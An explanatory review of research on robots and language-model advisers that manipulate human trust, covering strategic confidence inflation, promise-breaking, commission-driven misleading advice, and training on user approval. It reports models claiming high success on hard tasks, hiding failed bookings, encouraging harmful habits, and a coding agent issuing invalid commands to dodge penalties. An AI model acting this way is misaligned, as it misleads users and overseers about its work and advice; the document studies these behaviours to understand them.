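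The robot lowers trust because it shares a score with the person, so a broken glass counts equally against both. It gains from trust when people let it do tasks it does well, but loses when they let it do tasks it does badly. Without the 9-point penalty for a broken glass, each attempt on the glass would earn the robot 0.3 points on average. It would then have reason to keep trust high even though it would break nine glasses in ten. An adviser paid only when people follow its advice and the advice succeeds would have the same incentive.

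Deliberate failure correctly warns the person about the glass, but it does so by misleading them about the bottles. Whether this is a legitimate way to correct someone's trust is a separate question. The arm failed on purpose partly because it could not talk. A robot that could talk might say that it often drops glasses. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that robots in search and rescue teams monitor trust throughout a mission, and that timely warnings about a robot's limits be used to lower trust when it is too high. They have not yet tested their framework as a whole.

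Asking for help is another honest signal. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied people supervising a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The team scores 3 when the robot succeeds alone, 1 when it asks the person to take over, and −4 when it fails. If the supervisor never interrupts, the robot should ask whenever its chance of success is below 5/7, or about 71%. A model fitted to people's behaviour suggested that asking for help with a difficult object can raise trust. In a second experiment, a robot that considered trust when deciding whether to ask outperformed one that did not.

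### When distrust is useful to the robot

Chen's robot lowers trust only when trust is too high. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated one that lowers it when it is already too low. A person and a robot search 15 sites that may contain a threat. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear. Gear costs time, and going without it risks injury. Combining the two gives these costs per site:

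| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Trust in this model is both the share of the person's experience with the robot that has been good and the chance that the person follows a recommendation. A wrong recommendation counts twice as heavily as a right one. Guo and colleagues tried two assumptions about people who don't follow a recommendation. In one, people do the opposite, which the paper calls reverse psychology. In the other, they ignore the recommendation and use their own judgement.

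Suppose trust is 0.2, a threat is certain, and the person tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. If the robot recommends wearing gear, the person wears it only 20% of the time, and the expected loss is about 100. If the robot recommends going without, the person wears gear 80% of the time, and the expected loss falls to about 71. The false recommendation also lowers trust further, because the person finds the threat and sees that the robot was wrong. The person is then more likely to do the opposite at the next site, which makes the next false recommendation even more effective.

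A person who trusts this robot 20% of the time is as useful to it as one who trusts it 80% of the time, because both are equally predictable. The least useful level of trust is 50%, where the robot's advice has no effect on the chance that the person wears gear. From there the robot can gain by either raising or lowering trust, and lowering it is faster because wrong recommendations change trust more than correct ones do. If trust is already low, the robot keeps lowering it, even though the robot and the person have exactly the same goal of finishing quickly and without injury.

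The manipulation disappeared when the simulated robot assumed that distrustful people use their own judgement. False advice then had no benefit, because people who followed it would choose wrongly, people who ignored it would be unaffected, and everyone would trust the robot less at the next site. The robot also had better information than the person, so it gained by being followed. When Guo and colleagues had the robot plan as though the person's information were better, it favoured low trust, because on that assumption the team would do better if the person ignored its advice.

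### Rewarding the robot for gaining trust

To stop the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's reward whenever its recommendation matched what was at the site. The bonus started at about 30 points and shrank to almost nothing by the last site, so the incentive to gain trust was strongest early, when trust could still help at later sites. With several sites left, the robot now gave honest recommendations in most situations, even when trust was slightly below 50%. At the last site it still misled distrustful people, because the bonus was tiny and trust could no longer help it.

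The bonus barely changed the average mission score when people started out trusting the robot. With initial trust of 0.67 and an accurate robot, the score went from −798 to −801. With initial trust of 0.33, the score fell from −768 to −833, and final trust was 0.35 instead of 0.22. The bonus therefore mostly stopped the robot from making distrustful people more distrustful, and did little to win them over.

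That cost assumes the robot is right about how distrustful people behave. Guo and colleagues also ran simulations in which it planned for people who do the opposite, but the people actually used their own judgement. With low initial trust and an accurate robot, the scores were:

| What distrustful people actually do | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the recommendation | −768 | −833 |
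| Use their own judgement | −809 | −763 |

The bonus improved the score by 46 points when the robot was wrong about people, because its false recommendations were then just bad advice. A robot that correctly assumed people would use their own judgement scored even higher, at −711. The case for manipulation therefore depends on a guess about human behaviour. Guo and colleagues support it with research on how people respond to other people, but did not test the guess with a robot.

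The size of the bonus was also a matter of judgement. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, worked out how to limit in advance how much of the mission the robot will sacrifice to gain trust. They gave each state of the person's trust a score, and rewarded the robot for the change in that score after every site. If the score goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4, the robot gains 2 and loses 1, for a total of 1, the difference between the last score and the first. The robot therefore can't gain by losing trust and winning it back. Because only the starting and final scores matter, designers can cap the sacrifice by limiting how far apart those scores can be.

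With a generous cap, the simulated robot was honest in most situations. It also came to value distrustful people more than trusting ones, probably because it could gain more reward by winning them over. This side effect of rewarding trust itself did little harm in the simulation, where the robot could gain trust only by being right. An adviser that could also gain trust through flattery or a confident manner would get the same reward without becoming more accurate.

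Even when trust depends on accuracy, people have to find out whether the advice was accurate. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a card game in which a player must decide whether to accuse an opponent of cheating, with advice from a robot that secretly knows the answer. The robot learned from 8,000 recorded games instead of calculating a plan from a model. When its reward depended only on the team's results, it too learned to give false advice to distrustful players.

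| | False advice that worked, opponent cheating | False advice that worked, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for team results only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Added reward for trust when trust is low | 192 | 1,468 |

When the opponent is cheating, the robot says "don't accuse", but the distrustful player accuses anyway. The cards are turned over, and the player sees that the advice was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the robot says "accuse", but the player doesn't, so the cards stay face down and the player can't find out that the advice was wrong. Adding a reward for trust cut false advice by more than half overall, but more than tripled the kind that players could not discover. Yu and colleagues call this a good balance between trust and performance. It looks worse as a model for an AI adviser, whose users often can't check the advice they get.

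Performance also suffered. When trust was low, players judged the opponent correctly 42% of the time with the trust-rewarded robot, 73% with the robot rewarded only for results, and 53% with a robot that gave random advice.

### When the robot and the person want different things

The robots discussed so far all had the same goal as the person they worked with, so even their deception was meant to help the team. A company's AI adviser may also serve the company's interests. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a robot and a person are setting a table. Both want plenty of plates on it, but each would rather the other carried them. The person doesn't know how much effort it takes the robot to carry plates, and has to guess from what it does.

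The robot can easily carry two plates on each of two trips. In one version, it brings only one on the first trip. A trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates on the next trip while the robot rests. A more suspicious person realises that the robot may be pretending and leaves it to do the work.

| | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
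| Trusting person | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Suspicious person | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |

The robot gains 0.4 from the deception, and the person loses 2. Suspicion protects the person here only because they already have good reason to think carrying is easy for the robot. If they start with no idea how easy it is, the robot can mislead them even when they are suspicious.

Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to balance a virtual pendulum with a robot's help. The robot's goals were to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person more involved. Each person tried two versions, one that simply helped and one that deliberately tipped the pendulum at the start. People put in more effort with the robot that tipped the pendulum, although the pendulum spent less time upright. They also tended to think that keeping the pendulum upright was not this robot's goal, yet they were about as confident that they understood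 its goal as they were with the one that simply helped. The researchers had a benign use in mind, such as stopping rehabilitation robots from doing too much of a patient's exercise.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) examines how robots can keep influencing people who encounter them repeatedly. It defines influence as changing a person's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's reward. A self-driving car that edges into a lane may get the driver behind to slow down the first few times, but the driver may later speed up to block it. Sagheb and colleagues designed robots that predict this adaptation and plan around it. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, these robots kept their influence over repeated encounters better than earlier designs did.

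A robot can lose people's trust by acting to keep its influence over them. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive a simulated car while a robot car repeatedly tried to merge in front of them. Each person met three versions of the robot, 20 times each. One drove predictably and signalled that it would give way, and people learned to take advantage of it. Another was deliberately hard to predict, which made people yield. The third drove predictably but switched to unpredictable driving when it had been failing to merge or when the driver seemed to expect it to give way.

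On a seven-point scale, people's median trust in the robot to behave safely was 5 for the predictable version, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. The switching version got people to yield about as often as the unpredictable one and lost somewhat less trust, but people found it just as uncomfortable to drive beside. Mun and colleagues also ran the switching version on real vehicles.

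A merging car gains when other drivers are unsure of it, but an adviser usually has the opposite incentive, because it gains when people follow its advice. Still, the switching resembles the bad adviser's mix of truth and lies in Bénabou and Laroque's model.

Most of these robots had another advantage that an ordinary AI adviser may lack. Their designers gave them a model of how people respond, and often a measure of trust, then set the rewards by hand for a task with a handful of possible actions. The robots only had to find the best plan, and did not have to discover that trust affects what people do or invent a way to change trust.

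## Language models told they are paid for being relied on

The robots' designers wrote each reward into a planning program. With a language model, researchers can describe the reward in the prompt and see what the model does. Two studies from 2026 used this method to make language models act as advisers. In one, a model regularly overstated its chance of success to win work, but in the other, eight models mostly gave the true answer plus a small, constant exaggeration.

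### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a user who has to decide whether to hand a task to an AI agent. Suppose a software engineer wants to build a feature worth 10. Building it alone always works but takes effort worth 6, which leaves 4. The agent charges a fee of 2 and may fail. If its chance of success is *p*, delegating is worth on average:

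10*p* − 2

This is more than 4 when *p* is above 60%, so the engineer should delegate above that point and do the work alone below it.

The agent knows its chance of success on each task, which in the version the researchers tested is 85% for an easy task and 15% for a hard one. It reports one of these figures before the engineer decides, so in effect it advises the engineer on whether to hire it. If hired, the agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds, so it is paid for being relied on. The engineer can see how the agent performs only by delegating to it.

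The engineer does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports the true figure, while a strategic one reports whatever brings in the most fees. A more able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. The game lasts two rounds, and the engineer revises both beliefs after the first. A failure could be due to dishonesty, low ability or bad luck.

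If the engineer believed that all agents, including strategic ones, reported honestly, the engineer would take a report of 85% to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim 85%, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that, for this reason, strategic agents do not report honestly in equilibrium in either round. In Sobel's model, by contrast, a single lie would expose the enemy adviser.

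### When the agent inflates its confidence

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on whether its reputation would survive a failure. Suppose the engineer initially sees a 50% chance that the agent is honest and a 50% chance that it is more able, and expects a strategic agent to claim an 85% chance of success on every task. There are 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The agent claims 85% on all the easy tasks and, if it is strategic, on the hard ones too, which adds 25 high reports on average. The tasks with these 75 high reports succeed about 62% of the time, so the engineer still delegates, even though they know that a third of the reports are false.

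If the agent then fails, the engineer's estimate that it is honest drops from 50% to 13%, and the engineer does not delegate again. A strategic agent with a hard task in the first round therefore faces this choice:

| Report on a hard task | Fee now | Expected fee next round |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (false) | 2 | 0.3 |
| 15% (true) | 0 | 2 |

The false report earns a second fee only if the agent gets lucky, a 15% chance. The true report loses the first fee but convinces the engineer that the agent is honest, so the agent can safely claim 85% in the next round. If both rounds count equally, bluffing earns 2.3 and honesty earns 2, but if the second round counts double, bluffing earns 2.6 and honesty earns 4. The agent always bluffs here if the first round counts for more than 85% as much as the second.

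An agent that cares more about the future still bluffs sometimes, because if it never did, the user would again see failures as innocent. Its bluffing rate then depends on the user's beliefs, and greater patience does not lower it. Across the nine combinations of beliefs in the experiment where one failure would end the user's trust, patient agents were predicted to bluff on 14% to 93% of hard tasks.

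An engineer may start out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is more able. After a failure, the engineer still thinks the agent is 75% likely to be honest, and delegates again. A strategic agent can then bluff every time, however much it values the future, because reputation restrains an agent less when the user already trusts it highly.

A short horizon can make the agent less honest in this game, the opposite of its effect in Oberman's model.

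A strategic agent may also understate its confidence by calling an easy task hard. This helps the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. That can happen if the user suspects that most high reports come from agents with hard tasks. Honest agents weaken this suspicion because they always report easy tasks as easy. Arghal and colleagues prove that understatement can occur in equilibrium only if the user thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be honest. Even then, strategic agents also overstate their chances on some hard tasks.

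### Claiming 85% on tasks with a 15% chance

The researchers then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. The prompt gave the rules and payoffs and described the user as rational. It also stated the model's true chance of success on the task, so a false report could not come from the model misjudging its own chances. The researchers tried 25 combinations of user beliefs with each of four weights on the first round. In every case they queried the model 20 times about each kind of task, for 4,000 queries in all. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the fee it expected from each option in this round and the next.

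The model reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks where its actual chance was 15%. It reported its chance correctly on 98% of easy tasks. When the first round counted most, it bluffed about 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent will always bluff.

The model held back from bluffing partly because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. In cases where the user would always delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance of this at 68% on average. When its estimates implied that one report would pay more, it chose that report 95% of the time. A model that predicted users more accurately might therefore bluff more often.

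The model also bluffed more when the first round counted for more. Its bluffing rate rose by about 15 percentage points between the lowest and highest weights, mostly near the threshold the theory predicts. But the same rise appeared when the agent's reputation would have survived a failure, where the theory predicts no change. The model seems to have responded to the general trade-off even where it didn't apply.

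Besides describing the fee, the prompt told the model that it was "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and that a strategic agent's report "need not match its true probability". No version of this test offered the same fee without that role, so the 56% figure is better evidence of how the model plays a self-interested agent than of whether a fee alone would lead it to bluff. The bluffing rate also varied with the wording, from 62% to 86% across four other prompts with the same payoffs.

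A second test used real multiple-choice maths questions, and the model had to judge its own chance of being right. It could report any confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game, and compared 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
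| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 19, but most of the increase came from worse answers, and the researchers could not establish why the answers got worse. A clearer sign of distortion is that the model's confidence became a much weaker indicator of whether it was right. In the game, the model reported exactly 100% confidence in 56% of cases, so a user would have had little basis for deciding which answers to check.

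### What the user loses

In the engineer's example, delegating an easy task is worth 2.5 more than doing it alone, and delegating a hard one is worth 4.5 less. If half of 100 tasks are easy, an honest agent therefore adds 125. If the agent also claims 85% on 56% of the hard tasks, an engineer who believes it will delegate those 28 tasks too and lose 126 on them, for a net loss of 1 compared with doing all the tasks alone.

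Even an engineer who knows that the agent bluffs can't tell which tasks are easy. Tasks with high reports now succeed 59.9% of the time, just under the 60% threshold, so the engineer's best response is to ignore the agent and do everything alone. This avoids the losses but gives up the 125 that an honest agent would have added.

Arghal and colleagues did a similar calculation across all the beliefs they tested, including cases where most agents are honest. A user who took reports at face value lost 68% of the gains that honest agents would have brought. 71% of that loss, or about 48% of the original gains, came from information that no user could recover. A user who knew exactly how strategic agents report, and how common they are, could recover the rest.

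These figures rest partly on an assumption. The model made choices only in the first round, and the researchers assumed that strategic agents would always bluff in the second, which accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. When every agent was strategic, trusting users were better off than with no agent only if at least 64% of agents were the more able kind.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

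In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, the adviser has a different kind of motive. Suppose a client is deciding what share of their savings to put into a fund. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser wants the client to invest 12 percentage points more than the right share, and the client knows this.

If the client believed exact figures, the adviser would add 12 points. The client would learn to subtract 12, which would give the adviser a reason to add more, and so on. So exact figures can't be credible in equilibrium. The adviser can still credibly say whether the right share is "low" or "high", as long as the cutoff between them is in the right place.

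Call that line *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A client who hears "low" chooses the middle of the low range, *t*/2. A client who hears "high" chooses the middle of the high range, (1 + *t*)/2. When the right share is exactly *t*, the adviser must have no preference between the two messages, so its target of *t* + 0.12 has to be halfway between the client's two choices:

*t* + 0.12 = *t*/2 + 0.25

This gives *t* = 0.26, so the low range is 0.26 long and the high range is 0.74 long. The client invests either 13% or 63%. If the right share is 26%, the adviser wants 38%, which is equally far from 13% and 63%.

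Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.48 here. A third range would not fit, because the second would have to be longer than 0.48 and the third longer than 0.96. With a bias of one percentage point, seven ranges fit, so an adviser whose interests are closer to the client's can convey more.

### Eight models that add a constant

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave like this adviser. Each of eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, was given a true value between 0 and 1, the size of its bias and the payoff rule, and had to send one short message to a receiver. The study used 200 values and five levels of bias, including zero. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed honesty.

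None of these prompts led the models to give ranges. The models mostly gave the true value plus their bias. For example, if the right share was 40% and the bias was 12 points, a typical message would be "0.52". With no bias, they gave the true value exactly. With a bias of one point, 99.5% of messages were within 0.002 of the true value plus the bias.

The researchers scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. At the largest bias, the models averaged about 0.82, excluding Llama 3.3, which often ignored the required format. The best equilibrium in the theory scores 0.18. Telling models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, though less as interests diverge.

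Whether these messages were honest depends on who receives them. The receiver in this study was a statistical program fitted to each model's own messages, so it learned to undo the exaggeration, and the model gained nothing by exaggerating. The study did not include a client who took the messages at face value. Such a client would respond to "0.52" by investing 52%, the amount that best served the adviser. The result is reassuring about users who know the adviser's bias and have seen many of its earlier messages, but few people who ask a shopping assistant for advice are in that position.

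Being vague would also have left the adviser worse off. With a bias of 12 points, the average squared distance between the receiver's choice and the adviser's target is 0.050 if the adviser speaks in two ranges and 0.014 if it reveals the truth. When the prompt said how many ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, so lack of ability was not the only obstacle to vagueness. Across all the models, this hint made the adviser's own result worse in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show what models would do if vagueness helped the adviser.

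### Why the results differ

| | *The Confidence Game* | *Truthful AI Advisors* |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reports | 15% or 85% in the main test | Any short message |
| Adviser's reward | A fixed fee if the user delegates | Higher the closer the user's choice is to a target |
| Receiver's knowledge | Unsure whether the agent is honest | Learns from the adviser's own messages |
| Rounds in the prompt | Two | One |
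| Adviser's role | "Strategic" agent | Sender with a stated bias |

One difference is the form of the report, but limiting it to two figures cannot be the whole explanation. With only two figures available, a false 85% looks the same as a true one, whereas adding 12 points to every figure keeps them all distinct, so the receiver can subtract the 12. But the maths test allowed any confidence level, and the reports still became less informative because so many were at the top of the scale.

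The rewards probably matter more. The agent in the Confidence Game earns the full fee once the user's estimate passes 60%, and has no reason to stop at a modest exaggeration. The biased adviser, by contrast, loses if the receiver overshoots its target. A third experiment suggests that all-or-nothing rewards encourage exaggeration. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents, running on Qwen and DeepSeek models, report how confident they were in their contributions. When the two most confident agents would be selected, agents stated confidence 22 points higher than when they were neutrally asked to report again, and 96% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff.

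Adding a score for accurate confidence cut the increase to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff. The score penalised the square of the error, so overstating by 10 points, for example, added on average only a hundredth of the maximum penalty, while crossing the cutoff won the whole prize. Because Zhou and colleagues compared each report with a neutral one, their experiment is better evidence than the Confidence Game that a stated reward itself changes what models report.

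Repetition is a less likely explanation. A second round gives the agent a reputation to protect, which should make it more honest, yet the model in the Confidence Game, which was told there would be two rounds, distorted more. Neither study actually included a second round with a user.

The user's uncertainty may also matter, because an adviser has a chance of passing for honest only if the user doesn't already know it is biased. The role given in the prompt may matter as well, since one study called the model strategic and the other gave it a payoff rule. Neither study changed these features one at a time, so their results cannot show how much each contributed.

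Language models can deceive users without being told to. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) had four smaller reasoning models play a financial adviser on commission, among other roles. One product paid the adviser the most but gave the investor the lowest return and the highest risk. The prompt never asked for deception, yet every model sometimes recommended this product and sometimes a better one from the same starting point. The researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, so their data do not show how often a model would mislead a real client.

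### Promises over ten rounds

A user who saw every outcome should find it easier to hold an adviser to account. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created similar conditions in *When Agents Lie*, where groups of five agents played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. They then saw everyone's choices and earnings, and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The prompt for the next round included those ratings.

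Across six games with groups of identical models, the share of broken promises ranged from 0% to 98.6%. In one game, five diners split the bill equally, which gave each a reason to order the expensive dish. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round, only 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. Its average trust rating rose from 1 to 2.9. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its promises throughout, and its trust rating stayed close to 1. In another game, where everyone loses unless one player volunteers, GPT-5.2 broke more promises as the rounds went on.

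Repeated play with visible results therefore made some, but not all, models more honest. In the cases with the most broken promises, the models had written in their private plans more than 90% of the time that they intended to break them. Visible results also let the agents compare each announcement with what followed, so they could learn to mistrust. In the Confidence Game, the user can make that comparison only after delegating.

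Some broken promises hurt no one. Llama 4 Maverick's agents broke 98% of their promises in the diners' game, but mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. As a result, they all earned more than GPT-5.2's agents. Promise-breaking rates alone are a poor measure of how much an untrustworthy adviser would harm its users.

A receiver can also protect itself by becoming more suspicious. In *Verification Required* (2026), one language model tried to persuade another under rules that varied how credible the sender's information was, and the receiver became more suspicious and pessimistic as credibility weakened. Under a disclosure rule, the sender largely stopped making things up but told the receiver only the favourable facts, a kind of manipulation that a record of true statements would not reveal.

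### Describing a reward and training on one

In all these experiments, the reward was only described in a prompt, and winning a fee did not make the model more likely to bluff next time. The results show how the model responds to a description of an incentive. Training it on a real incentive could produce more deception or less.

A shopping assistant trained on how often customers accept its recommendations could learn to make confident claims even if no prompt ever mentions a commission. The same assistant might still refuse to exaggerate when a researcher's prompt offers it a fee, because earlier training taught it to resist obvious invitations to lie. Passing the researcher's test would therefore not show that the company's training had no effect on its advice. Conversely, a model that bluffs when a prompt describes it as strategic might never bluff in ordinary use.

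These experiments may not generalise, even as tests of how models respond to instructions. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. For each of the first five settings, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated others. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. For example, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product.

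The effect of a stated reward also varied between settings. In a bargaining game that deducted points for each false claim, the size of the penalty affected behaviour more than anything else Zaman and colleagues varied. In the sales setting, which is closer to ordinary advice, the size of the reward mattered least. Product quality had more than eight times as much effect, and models misled buyers more when the truth would lose the sale. A test that offers a sales assistant a bigger commission for recommending a good product could therefore miss the conditions in which the assistant misleads people.

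Experiments that train models on a reward have given mixed results so far. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models that were rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. When the listener was stubborn, the models went from inventing about one false claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also became more persuasive, so the reward was reinforcing a method that worked.

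*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested a model with prompts that set up a conflict of interest. The model deceived in 51% of cases before any further training. Training it towards business goals with a reward for outcomes did not clearly increase that rate, although a larger training run might have. Fine-tuning it towards honesty with the same kind of reward reduced the rate to 40%.

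## Language models trained on users' approval or choices

A model trained on users' reactions answers many questions, and users approve of some answers or act on them. The users may be real people or other language models simulating them. Training then makes similar answers more likely, and developers repeat the process with the adjusted model. The model needs no information about what earns its reward for this process to work.

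The effect of a small difference in approval grows over many rounds of training. In a hypothetical example, an assistant sounds confident in 10% of its answers and hedges in the rest, and is equally accurate either way. Users approve of 60% of the confident answers and 50% of the hedged ones, and after each round the assistant reproduces the mix of answers that users approved of. It sounds confident 12% of the time after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. Any habit that raises approval can spread this way, including checking facts and praising the user.

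When users rate an answer as soon as they read it, they tend to rate agreement highly. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for users' well-being, describes how such ratings train a model to treat sympathy with a user as a reason to endorse the user's beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

### Code suggestions rewarded when users accept them

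The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the company began training the feature on these choices. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average:

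0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

This training rewards the model when users accept its suggestions and penalizes it when they ignore them. Without the penalty, the model could never lose by making a suggestion, so it would interrupt constantly. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they didn't want.

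The reward does not directly encourage correct code, since a suggestion with a hidden bug earns the same 0.75 as a sound one if the programmer accepts it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. That reward doesn't depend on whether the code later works either. A model could do well under either scheme by writing code that looks right at a glance, although Jackson and colleagues do not report whether bugs became more or less common.

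Cursor later used users' live reactions to train Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.3% more often after training, and that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether someone accepts it, because programmers often remove code that fails.

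Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training system discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers corrected both problems. They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, so each one ends up as a bug report. That may be true of tricks that annoy people or show up in monitoring, but an agent that misled users into being satisfied would generate few complaints.

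### A chatbot trained to earn hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one in every 1,000 replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart. They used its predictions, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of the chatbot. They tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts from live users.

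| | No weight on hearts | Small weight | Large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Training on its predictions therefore did little to reward accuracy.

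The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Sending users away is unlikely to build a long relationship with them. The chatbot had learned to win approval for the current reply, even where this probably made it less engaging.

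Developers can also select for longer-term effects when they choose which version to release. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who like a chatbot may both give hearts and come back. But they suggest using predicted hearts to help decide which versions to release, and list retention and trust among the signals to optimise in future. A company that chose versions by retention would favour whatever kept people coming back, even if training had scored every reply separately.

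### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of whether a chatbot trained on user feedback learns to harm users. The researchers used simulated users because it would be unethical to run the test on real people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by a language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The researchers repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

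| Setting | What raised ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | Hiding the fact that the booking system had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

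At first the model behaved almost entirely well, except in some of its advice about risky actions. Within a few rounds it began to give harmful replies, which became more extreme. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways. All these models are weak by 2026 standards, so their rates of harmful behaviour are a poor guide to those of current assistants. But the process that selected the behaviour does not depend on a model being weak, and Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

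### Advice rewarded by what the user does

The setting with risky actions is the closest to the case of an adviser whose reward depends on a user's decision. Each simulated user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or an extreme sport. One is stressed at work and asks whether online bingo would be a safe way to relax. After the model replies, another language model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw based on that estimate determines whether they do. The conversation then continues for one more turn. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which could raise the ratings they give afterwards.

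Suppose users who take the risky action rate the answer they received 8 on average, and those who don't rate it 6. If a balanced answer leads 30% of users to take the action, its average rating is 6.6. If an answer that leaves out the risks leads 70% to take it, its average is 7.4. Training will favour the second answer even if users would have rated both the same before acting. The model in the experiment learned to omit negative consequences, and greatly increased the share of users who took the risky action.

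This reward resembles one for advice that is followed and succeeds, except that the user judges success too soon, for example after a fun first evening of gambling but before the debts arrive. It also differs from an ordinary reward for being followed, because a user who ignored the model's warning and enjoyed the evening could still give a high rating. The model gained by steering people towards whatever would please them soonest. Users' trust might have helped it do this, but the conversation ended after two turns, so it had little opportunity to build trust and then use it.

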